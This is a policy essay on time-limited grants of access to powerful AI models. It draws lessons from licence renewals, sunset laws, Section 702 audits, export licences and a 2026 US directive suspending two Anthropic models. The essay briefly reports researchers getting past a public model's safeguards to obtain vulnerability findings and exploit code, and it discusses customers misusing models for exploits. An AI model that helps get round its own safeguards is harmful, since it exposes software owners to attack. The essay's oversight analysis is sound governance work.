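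An appeal could extend the grant further. Michigan's *24.291 Licensing; applicability of contested case provisions; expiration of license* lets a licensee who loses a renewal decision keep the existing licence until the last day for seeking review in court. If the provider copied this rule with a 60-day window, a refusal on 21 July would leave the grant in place until 19 September. Michigan limits the danger by leaving any emergency suspension in force. The provider could also suspend the tester as soon as it found the exploits, but it couldn't suspend anyone for misuse it had not yet discovered.

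An earlier deadline would help in both versions. APHIS requires licensees to apply at least 90 days before their licences expire. For the testing firm, that would be 1 April, and a seven-week review would finish on 20 May. The honest firm would keep its access throughout, and the provider would discover the dishonest tester's exploits almost six weeks before the grant was due to end. But the reviewer would see only the first nine months of use, so a tester could wait until the review was over before misusing the model.

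APHIS also gives a business up to three attempts to pass the inspection, all within 60 days of the first. An existing licensee that fails the third can appeal and keep working until a senior official decides, but a new applicant cannot start until it has a licence. When APHIS introduced the system, it randomly assigned licensees to three annual groups to avoid overwhelming its inspectors. An AI provider that set the same end date for every existing grant would create the kind of queue that cut off the honest firm.

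Some reviews will still run late. According to the Attorney General's manual, the first draft of the 1946 Act would have treated a licence application as granted if the agency did not decide it or set a hearing within 60 days. Congress dropped that provision and asked agencies to act with "reasonable dispatch". Automatically renewing access would be reckless for a model that can help attack a power grid, but cutting customers off when a review is late would punish them for the provider's delay.

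A provider could reduce access instead of choosing between these extremes. Anthropic already gives applicants for its higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application. If it did the same at renewal, the testing firm could keep analysing malware and checking reported flaws but would have to stop developing exploits. That would still hurt an honest firm, so the provider should partly compensate it, perhaps by refunding fees for each day the review ran late.

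## Sunset clauses in laws and operating licences

Legislatures have for decades passed laws that expire unless renewed, and they usually renew them. The reviews have still done some good, mostly by prompting changes to the terms of those laws. In the best-documented case, a US surveillance power, auditors and judges found most of the misuse between renewal deadlines.

A sunset clause ends a law, agency or licence on a set date unless someone with the authority to renew it does so. When a law expires, the rule or power it created ends for everyone it applied to. When an agency closes, another body may take over its work. When a licence expires, only its holder loses permission.

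An access grant is like a licence, in that a reviewer at the AI company is supposed to apply criteria to one customer. Legislatures decide whether to renew laws and agencies by majority vote, often for reasons unrelated to how anyone used the power. But laws and agencies can still show whether a deadline makes people examine something they would otherwise ignore, and whether they ever let it lapse afterwards.

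A licence and the law that requires it have opposite effects when they expire. If a state's law requiring barbers to be licensed lapses, anyone may cut hair, but a barber whose own licence lapses has to stop.

### State sunset reviews

Colorado created the first state sunset process in 1976. Texas followed in 1977, and 34 more states have since adopted some version, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* A Texas agency closes automatically on its sunset date unless legislators vote to keep it, usually for 12 more years. The commission evaluates the agency beforehand and recommends what to do.

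Few agencies close after a sunset review. In the first 40 years of its reviews, Texas abolished 38 agencies and programmes and consolidated 46, according to *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017). A consolidated agency's work may carry on under another name. In 2017 the legislature continued the boards that license doctors, nurses, dentists, pharmacists, optometrists and chiropractors, among others.

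Agencies often change after a review, however. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2016–2017* (2017) counts 193 changes to statutes and 147 instructions to agency managers. In 2024–25 the commission evaluated 13 bodies, and the legislature adopted 76 per cent of its recommendations on funding and statutes, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The commission expects that round to save about $135 million over five years, compared with the $5.8 million it expected from the 2017 round. The savings estimates deserve some caution because the commission is valuing its own work, but the counts of changes are easier to check.

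Counting only refusals would therefore understate what a renewal review achieves. If a reviewer closes 15 of the testing firm's accounts because their holders have left the firm, the review has reduced the risk even though the firm keeps its grant.

The record is worse where states reviewed whether an occupation should need a licence at all. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), Thornton and Timmons found that states have rarely repealed occupational licensing, which directly affects nearly 30 per cent of US workers. Sunset reviews usually recommended keeping the licence. About half of the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended those laws, and many others held reviews less often. Thornton and Timmons blame intense lobbying by professional associations and the high cost of the reviews.

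An AI provider could face both problems, since its customers will press for renewal and a careful review takes up staff time.

Some states also hold "sunrise" reviews, which ask whether an occupation needs a licence before the legislature creates one. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* examined nearly 500 of these reviews and found that about 80 per cent declined to recommend a licence, a very different result from that of sunset reviews. The institute campaigns against licensing, and weak proposals may be more common than weak laws, so the two sets of reviews are not directly comparable. But reviewers plausibly find it easier to refuse something before anybody depends on it. By the time the testing firm's grant comes up for renewal, the firm will have hired people and signed contracts expecting to keep its access to the model.

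Sunset clauses seem to work best where expiry is a real possibility. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary of a 2025 study with Jones, reports that economic gains were most consistent where states put end dates on agencies, though their size and durability varied between states. End dates on individual rules helped only if legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise, Quandt concludes, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". These findings are associations, and states that review their agencies carefully may also be better governed in other ways.

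### Deciding again with more information

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) analyses statutes that end on a specified date unless Congress renews them. Lawmakers who face a new danger often have to act before they know how well a measure will work. The main argument for making the measure temporary is that they can see its effects before they decide whether to keep it.

The same reasoning applies to access grants. Suppose a provider gives ten testing firms access for a year. Nine of them will each do $10,000 worth of good a year and one will do $60,000 worth of damage, but the provider does not know which one. Together the grants are worth $30,000 a year. If the provider learns during the first year which firm is harmful, it can end that firm's grant and raise the value of the second year to $90,000. That $60,000 gain justifies the reviews if they cost less than $6,000 per firm. If the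 provider learns nothing about which firm is harmful, it pays for ten reviews and gets no benefit.

Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary legislation, argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. A deadline forces lawmakers to decide but does not provide evidence, which Texas pays a commission to collect. A provider would similarly need to decide, when it grants access, what it will want to know a year later and who will find out.

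Repeated deadlines also invite lobbying. A bill that must pass to keep an agency open is a good place to attach other provisions. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government. Permanent laws attract lobbyists too, and an interest group should be willing to spend more on a permanent favour than on one that lasts two years. Sunset clauses may therefore both increase lobbying and spread it over time.

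Something similar could happen when a grant comes up for renewal. The testing firm might ask for a stronger model and 20 more users in the same application, and a reviewer satisfied with the past year might approve everything. The firm's record with the old model is only weak evidence of what it would do with the new one, so the reviewer should decide the two requests separately.

### Section 702: a power renewed on records of its use

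The closest public precedent for renewal based on usage records is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. From 2008 it let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection includes messages from Americans. The FBI can search part of it by an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be for foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts, and be designed to avoid retrieving unrelated material.

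Section 702 had two time limits. Congress set an end date for the law, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to approve the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time. The law's end date is like an end date for a whole access programme. The court's approval is closer to the renewal of a single grant, because the judges first examine what particular agencies did with the power and how well they complied.

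Auditors found no significant problems in the early years. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper FBI searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rules, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Staff could search for many people in one batch, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

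Congress renewed the law in 2018 and required the agencies to adopt separate rules for searches. That October, the court found that the FBI's repeated improper searches made its procedures inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The violations continued, and those that the Justice Department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches on members of Congress and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

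The FBI made many of its fixes before the next deadline, under pressure from the court and the Justice Department. In 2019 it began requiring a written reason for each search on an American. In 2021 it changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which many had been searching by accident. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence.

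When Congress renewed the power in April 2024, it wrote several of these measures into law and added others. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve every search on an American in advance, and the Justice Department had to audit each one within 180 days. Congress also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. It made 56 changes in all, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). It also set the law to expire again in two years.

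The number of searches fell sharply. The counts below come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Each reporting year ends in November.

| Year | Search terms for Americans used by the FBI | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Staff already had to opt in to searching the data |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated violations |
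| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval in advance and an audit of every search, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full reporting year under the 2024 law |

More than half of the fall between 2022 and 2025 came before Congress passed the 2024 law. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve, since its leaders knew Congress would soon vote on the power. But the court and the auditors had also been demanding changes for years, and these figures are not enough to separate the two influences.

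In the year after April 2024, 98.66 per cent of the FBI's searches on Americans complied with the rules. At 2025's search volume, the remaining 1.34 per cent would be about 100 searches a year. The inspector general found that most violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors, but declined to conclude from one year of data that the reforms would last.

Earlier compliance rates are hard to compare with this one, because the Justice Department used to check only a sample of FBI offices. It audited some small offices once every four years. In one six-month period, 5.29 per cent of the searches in its sample broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst, the rate would have been 1.61 per cent. An AI provider that sampled a few of the testing firm's 40 employees could likewise find a very different rate of misuse depending on whether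 the sample included the one who was misusing the model.

Even an audit of every search covers only the searches that the system records. From 2014, one FBI system had a filter that let staff pick out a particular person's messages from a set of results. The Justice Department did not decide until February 2025 that each use of the filter counted as a new search. The system had not logged those uses, so nobody can say how many there were. Officials believe that most would have complied with the rules, because they narrowed searches that staff had already justified. Critics told CyberScoop that the audits still depend on the FBI to log its own searches properly.

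The drop in searches may also have a downside. Justice Department officials suggested to the oversight board that long forms, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline may deter staff from making searches they ought to make. Neither the department nor the FBI has studied this systematically. Reviews of access grants could have a similar effect. A testing firm that knows a reviewer will question every exploit may stop using the model for difficult, legitimate work, which would make its record look cleaner but leave its clients less well protected.

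### The 2026 deadline

Congress therefore had much better records in 2026 than in 2018, but it was short of independent people to interpret them. The oversight board normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business, but it had only one when its staff published their report in April, as Nextgov noted in *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies when the inspector general examined it.

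The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate. The next day Congress passed a second short extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House vote was 261 to 111. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day.

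Part of the dispute concerned how the FBI had used the power. A group of Republicans refused to renew it unless the FBI was required to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Other objections had little to do with how the power had been used, and the FBI could not have resolved them by complying better. Democrats withheld their votes to protest President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary director of national intelligence. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

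The lapse also had less effect than the warnings suggested. Before it, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that about 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the power. But under the law's transition rule, existing court orders stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. A month after the lapse, Roll Call found little urgency in Congress and attributed this partly to the continuing collection.

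By 20 November, Congress had still not renewed the law (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters wanted to renew it through the annual defence bill. In December 2023, Congress had put a four-month extension into that year's defence bill. When an extension is part of the defence bill, a legislator who wants to end the surveillance must vote against the whole bill.

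An AI provider could weaken its own end dates in a similar way. If the testing firm's grant expired but it could still finish any project it had already started, some projects might run for nine months, and neither the firm nor the reviewer would have much reason to hurry. A short, fixed period to finish existing work would protect clients and keep the end date meaningful.

If Congress does not act by March, the government will keep some surveillance powers, but it will generally have to seek a separate court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This is similar to moving someone with access to an AI model to a lower tier.

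### Nuclear licences and AI certificates

Operating licences are a closer match, because each has one holder and an official decides whether to renew it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 more. An operator that submits a sufficient application at least five years before expiry keeps its licence during the review, as it would under the general federal rule. The commission's staff examine how the operator will manage the ageing of the plant's long-lived parts.

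In 2007 the commission's inspector general audited these reviews. The auditors considered the renewal process comprehensive, but they found that staff reports often did not explain how the staff had checked an operator's claims or what supported their conclusions. Some passages repeated the operator's application almost word for word, so a reader could not tell whether the staff had verified a claim or merely copied it. These gaps did not prove that the staff had skipped any checks or that any plant was unsafe. The inspector general recommended standards for how reports describe the review method and support their conclusions.

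An AI provider's reviewers could easily fall into the same habit, since a firm's application will already contain well-written sentences about responsible use. Either the reviewer or the firm could have written "The firm used the model only for authorised testing". A more useful report would list the tests the reviewer checked and note, for example, that one client's permission was dated a week after the test began. The provider's managers could then check the reviewer's work, and the firm could challenge a specific finding.

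The European Union's AI Act limits how long a certificate for a high-risk AI system can last. Developers of certain high-risk systems need this certificate before they can sell them. It comes from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts for the period it states, up to five years for AI covered by the EU's product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and up to four years for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Many systems in the second group need no certificate, because the Act lets their developers assess the systems themselves.

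A developer can apply to extend a certificate, but each extension requires a reassessment and is subject to the same maximum length. If the system stops meeting the requirements before the certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. Developers must have a way to appeal.

Article 44 combines expiry, fresh proof, revocation and appeal, all of which a scheme for access grants would need. But the certificate covers the system, so notified bodies reassess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, not whether a particular customer used it properly. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so no certificate issued under it can be four years old yet, and it is too early to know whether notified bodies will reassess systems thoroughly or simply extend their certificates.

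## Export licences

A US export licence lets a company send particular goods, software or technical information abroad for a stated purpose until a stated date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences for dual-use items such as advanced chips. Each licence names the people involved and what they may do, so it is closer to an access grant than the EU's certificates are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export law against two AI models, and their customers lost access the same evening.

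### Four years for a named buyer and use

Under *Part 750*, BIS's rules for processing and issuing licences, a licence covers only the items, parties and end uses (what the buyer will do with the items) described in the application. If BIS licenses a US company to sell 20 lasers to a university in India for eye research, the company can't use that licence to supply a different university, and the first university can't use the lasers for weapons tests instead. The testing firm's grant is limited in much the same way.

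Licences generally last four years. Licences for goods that the government controls because they are in short supply last one year, and an emergency licence expires by the end of the following month. BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, in a version last updated in November 2024, also limited most firearms licences to one year. By March 2026, firearms fell under the general four-year rule. They were no less dangerous than before, so the length of a licence evidently depends on policy as well as on danger.

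A licence for goods also limits quantity and value. Once the company has shipped all 20 lasers, it can ship no more, even if three years remain. Licences for software and technology have no such limit, so they depend more on the expiry date. Access to a model is more like software, because the testing firm could send ten requests in a year or ten million. A provider could add a cap on usage, which would also restrict what a thief could do with a stolen account.

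When an export licence expires, the exporter must stop shipping, but a university that has already received lasers can keep using them. The expiry of an access grant ends the user's access to the hosted model. An end date is therefore a stronger control on a hosted model than on a laser, although a security-testing firm would keep any exploits the model had already written.

### Extensions, changes and revocation

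Part 750 contains no renewal review. A company that needs more time can write to BIS while its licence is still valid, enclosing a copy of the licence and explaining why it needs longer. It doesn't have to describe how the buyer has used earlier shipments. BIS generally agrees if, for example, the sale is part of a project lasting several years or the factory cannot make the goods in time. BIS will not change the parties or the destination countries as part of an extension.

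A company that wants to keep selling after its licence expires has to apply for a new one. BIS then considers the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, so a buyer's past conduct can count against it. This is the closest ordinary export licensing comes to a review of use, and it happens only if the company reapplies.

Like the animal-licensing rules, the export rules set an end date but require an earlier decision if certain things change. If the university changes only its name, BIS can approve the change and leave the licence in place. If a buyer has merged with another company or has new owners, the exporter should submit a new application. The exporter also needs written approval to transfer the licence to someone else, and BIS will approve only one transfer. Nobody has to tell BIS if the university moves to another address in India.

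BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. It can order a shipment already at sea to return or unload at the next port. If the applicant lied or hid an important fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

Export law gives licence applicants more warning than licence holders. If BIS intends to deny an application, it must write to the applicant within five days of that decision, giving the legal basis and, where national security allows, its specific concerns. The applicant then has 20 days to respond before BIS denies the licence, and can appeal afterwards. Under the general federal rule, licence holders usually have the stronger claim to a warning. Export law reverses this, presumably because a warning would give a dishonest exporter time to ship the goods.

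A four-year export licence expires after four years at the latest, but it can be revoked sooner. A company planning a factory around licensed equipment must allow for both the expiry date and the possibility of losing the licence at any time. The testing firm would be in the same position if its provider added a one-year term and kept its existing right to revoke access.

### Validated end users

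BIS can also approve a foreign buyer as a validated end user, which lets suppliers ship eligible items to it repeatedly without a licence for each sale. Under BIS's *Part 748*, as it stood in August 2025, the general version of this status is available in China and India, and buyers in China may use the items only for civil purposes.

To qualify, a buyer must show a record of using items appropriately and complying with export controls, and must agree to visits by US officials. It must promptly tell BIS if any information it provided changes in an important way. Suppliers and buyers keep records, and BIS reviews them periodically. The status has no end date, though BIS can revoke it.

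An exporter with an ordinary licence has to apply again when it expires, while a validated buyer can continue indefinitely but has agreed to inspections. Time-limited access to AI models would impose both burdens on the same customer, so its supporters need to explain what the end date adds to the inspections. One answer is that an end date forces a review before access can continue. Part 748 doesn't say how often BIS must inspect validated buyers, so if BIS is short of inspectors, a buyer could keep its status for years with hardly a visit.

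The version of the status for data centres involves something closer to a review of usage records. Twice a year, operators must report what equipment they have and when they received it. Some must also list their current customers. But a customer list shows who rented the chips, not what they used them for, so a company training a weapons model may look much like one training a translation model. Some of these requirements come from a January 2025 rule on AI exports that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

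Goods are easier to inspect when they stay in one place. An official who visits the Indian university can count 20 lasers and ask to see the eye clinic. A visit to a data centre can confirm that the chips are there, but may not reveal who is using them from another country. The testing firm's provider, by contrast, can see every request but not whether the client has given permission.

Before issuing a licence, BIS may check who the buyer is and whether the application is true. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in deciding the application. A renewal reviewer could reasonably do the same when the testing firm refuses to show a client's written permission. The provider shouldn't automatically treat a refusal as proof of misuse, because the client may have insisted on confidentiality, but it doesn't have to treat the check as passed.

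### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix have factories in China that depend on US chipmaking tools. As validated end users, they could receive eligible tools without a licence for each shipment. The US government withdrew that status in 2025 and replaced it with annual licences. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, the change brought yearly uncertainty about tool shipments.

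Introl says the Korean companies' old status expired, but Part 748 gives it no expiry date. Their open-ended permission was revoked, and only the annual licences that followed would end by default on a set date.

A one-year licence lasts a quarter of the normal term, which is a problem for chipmakers because a tool ordered in one year may arrive in the next, when the licence may have ended. BIS is willing to extend ordinary licences when production takes a long time, which suggests that it understands the problem. Grants of AI access could create a similar problem if a testing firm relied on a 12-month grant to sign an 18-month contract with a power company.

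The annual licences have an advantage over a status that BIS can revoke without warning, because the companies know when the next decision is due and can prepare for it. But BIS can still revoke the licences between those dates, and the companies now also lose their permission if a licence expires and is not renewed.

### A restriction that expires

Export law also has a restriction that expires by default, which restores the freedom to export. BIS (2012) created the 0Y521 series, a temporary classification for items, such as emerging technologies, that seem to need controls but are not yet on the control list. The Y stands for a letter that identifies the type of item, such as D for software. Once BIS puts an item in the series, exporters need a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

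The classification lasts one year, in which US officials should decide whether the item needs a permanent control and, if so, whether to propose one to other countries. If they do nothing, the item returns to the general category, which usually requires no licence. A missed deadline therefore benefits the exporter, whereas a customer with a time-limited access grant would lose access if officials missed the renewal date.

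BIS can extend the classification for a second and a third year if the United States has proposed an international control. It originally planned a firm limit of three years, which some commenters on the draft thought was already too long, but it removed the limit after concluding that negotiations might occasionally take longer. The official in charge of BIS can now extend the classification further by determining that this serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish each extension. An exporter cannot use the normal appeals process to challenge the classification.

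In January 2020, BIS used the 0Y521 series to restrict AI software that trained neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles and houses, in aerial and satellite imagery. The United States proposed an international control within the first year, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and held only limited discussions in 2021. BIS therefore extended the restriction twice, until 6 January 2023, according to its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

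Both extensions took effect on the anniversary of the original rule, and BIS attributed them to the group's delayed schedule. Exporters who had hoped the date would prompt BIS to reassess the software's dangers were mostly disappointed. Still, BIS had to publish an explanation, and exporters could see exactly which software was restricted and for how long. The companies affected by the June 2026 directive received neither a published explanation nor a clear statement of what was restricted and for how long.

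### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

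Commerce learned of the report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

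The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans whose access Commerce had not restricted. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date | What Commerce did | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nothing yet | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
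| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign nationals' access | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exempted named organisations for Mythos 5 | The named organisations, once Anthropic had reconnected them | Nobody |
| 30 June | Lifted the requirement for both models | A set of US organisations | The public, from 1 July |

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that certain transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to US chip companies about particular buyers in China. This letter, which covered every foreign national, was unprecedented.

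Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. In later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat much of the work. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce did not publish its evidence, which makes that claim much harder to assess.

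The secrecy also made the motives for the directive hard to judge. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the directive by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. A published reason would not have settled the argument, but both sides could have tested it.

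### Partial return and full release

On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations on a list called Annex A, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the remaining restrictions continued "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

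An organisation on the list had permission with no end date, and there were no stated criteria for staying on the list, so it would not have known how to prepare for a review.

Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

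Not all earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access when the legal requirement was lifted. The talks about other Glasswing partners continued, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them. Evidently, a formal restriction can still have practical effects through negotiation after it ends, and an excluded partner then has no order to challenge.

### Whether remote access is an export

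The directive depended on a disputed reading of the law, under which using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. Shipping a chip to Canada is plainly an export, but when someone in Canada sends a question to a model running in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only its answer is sent to Canada.

The Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud companies had relied on. Those opinions held that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. The June letter instead treated access through an API as a controlled release.

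Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Introl reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22. The bill is evidence for the older interpretation, since Congress would not need to create a power that BIS already had. But legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, so the bill does not refute Commerce's position.

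Commerce cited two legal powers. The first lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for concern about that risk. But the second power concerns particular countries, and the directive would have applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

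It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly because it said Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the requirement so quickly that a court may never need to decide that question.

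Whether remote access counts as an export affects who can control access grants. If it does, Commerce could require licences for foreign customers of many cloud services, and the testing firm might need approval from both its provider and the government. If it doesn't, the government needs a new law or the provider's cooperation. Commerce could make the rules clearer in either case. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in the 0Y521 series. Every developer would then know the threshold, and the restriction would have an end date.

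### Remote use of chips

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule about remote access to chips. US law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet by renting capacity in other countries (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

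The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

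BIS attached the requirement to the chips and counted remote use as part of their end use. This seems to have avoided the argument that caused problems for the June directive, because a chip shipped to Malaysia is clearly an export.

A data centre operator with no Chinese customers in January might sign one in June, so a review only at the end of a four-year licence would be far too late. The rule requires suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners, throughout the licence. The testing firm's provider might need to make similar checks on the firm, since a foreign company could buy the firm's parent without the firm's name or staff changing.

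The rule took effect on 19 November without the usual period for public comment, but companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Commerce gave Anthropic's customers no grace period in June. It may have thought that a bypass in a public model needed a faster response than a rental arrangement that had existed for years.

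### Sudden withdrawal and a known end date

When the June directive took effect, companies that used Anthropic's models had to find any software that called the disabled ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warned that software might do this without its users knowing, particularly if it automatically switched to Anthropic's latest model. Companies also had to check whether foreign staff could still reach a controlled model, and whether customer contracts or industry rules allowed them to use a replacement.

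If the testing firm had built its malware-analysis software on Fable 5, the software would have stopped working on the evening of Friday 12 June and returned on Wednesday 1 July, after 12 weekdays without the model. With a year's notice of the June date, the firm could have tested a replacement in May and avoided starting work that depended on Fable 5.

That is an advantage of a known date, but a dated grant would not have prevented the shutdown. Commerce acted because of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, so a customer with a clean record and 11 months left on its grant would have lost access along with everyone else. More frequent reviews of customers' records would not have helped them either.

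Commerce also could not sensibly have waited for grants to expire if the bypass had been as serious as it feared, because a technique that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities could do great damage within days. Any scheme for time-limited access therefore needs an emergency power to suspend it, and the June case is mainly evidence about how to limit that power.

One limit is an end date for the suspension itself. The one-year period of the 0Y521 series would have been too long to help here, since the episode lasted 18 days. If the suspension had lapsed after 14 days, Commerce would have had to decide by 26 June whether to continue it, and to give reasons if it did. Commerce did reconsider on that date, but it restored access only to the Mythos 5 partners it had chosen and left Fable 5's users waiting without a deadline.

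Another aim is to suspend as few people as possible. Anthropic had to disconnect millions of Americans because it could not separate them from foreign users quickly enough. Officials could name the organisations on Annex A, so they could restore those organisations' access before the public's. If a provider verified nationality when it issued grants and kept detailed records of each holder and its users, it could separate Americans from foreign users on the first evening.

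## Security clearances

A US security clearance depends on whether the government trusts a particular person with classified information, whereas an export licence depends mainly on the buyer and the intended use. Officials check the person before granting a clearance. For decades they repeated the checks at fixed intervals, and now they check continuously. Most of the checks concern the person's life rather than what they have done with the classified information they can see.

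### Eligibility and need to know

The three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to how much damage a leak could do. Executive Order 13526 lets people see classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that their official work requires that particular information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Chinese submarines has no right to read a Top Secret file on Iranian missiles.

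The need-to-know requirement corresponds to the purposes an access grant covers. It is harder to enforce than eligibility because somebody has to judge it whenever a person wants to see something new.

Eligibility can also outlast the job that required it. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, counts people who are eligible for access to secrets but don't currently have it. Some people in its figures have left but remain in the system, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which brings together the agencies that oversee federal vetting. Leftover eligibility is less dangerous than forgotten access to an AI model, because an eligible person still needs someone to give them the files, while anyone who can log in to the account can use the model.

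### Reinvestigation every five or ten years

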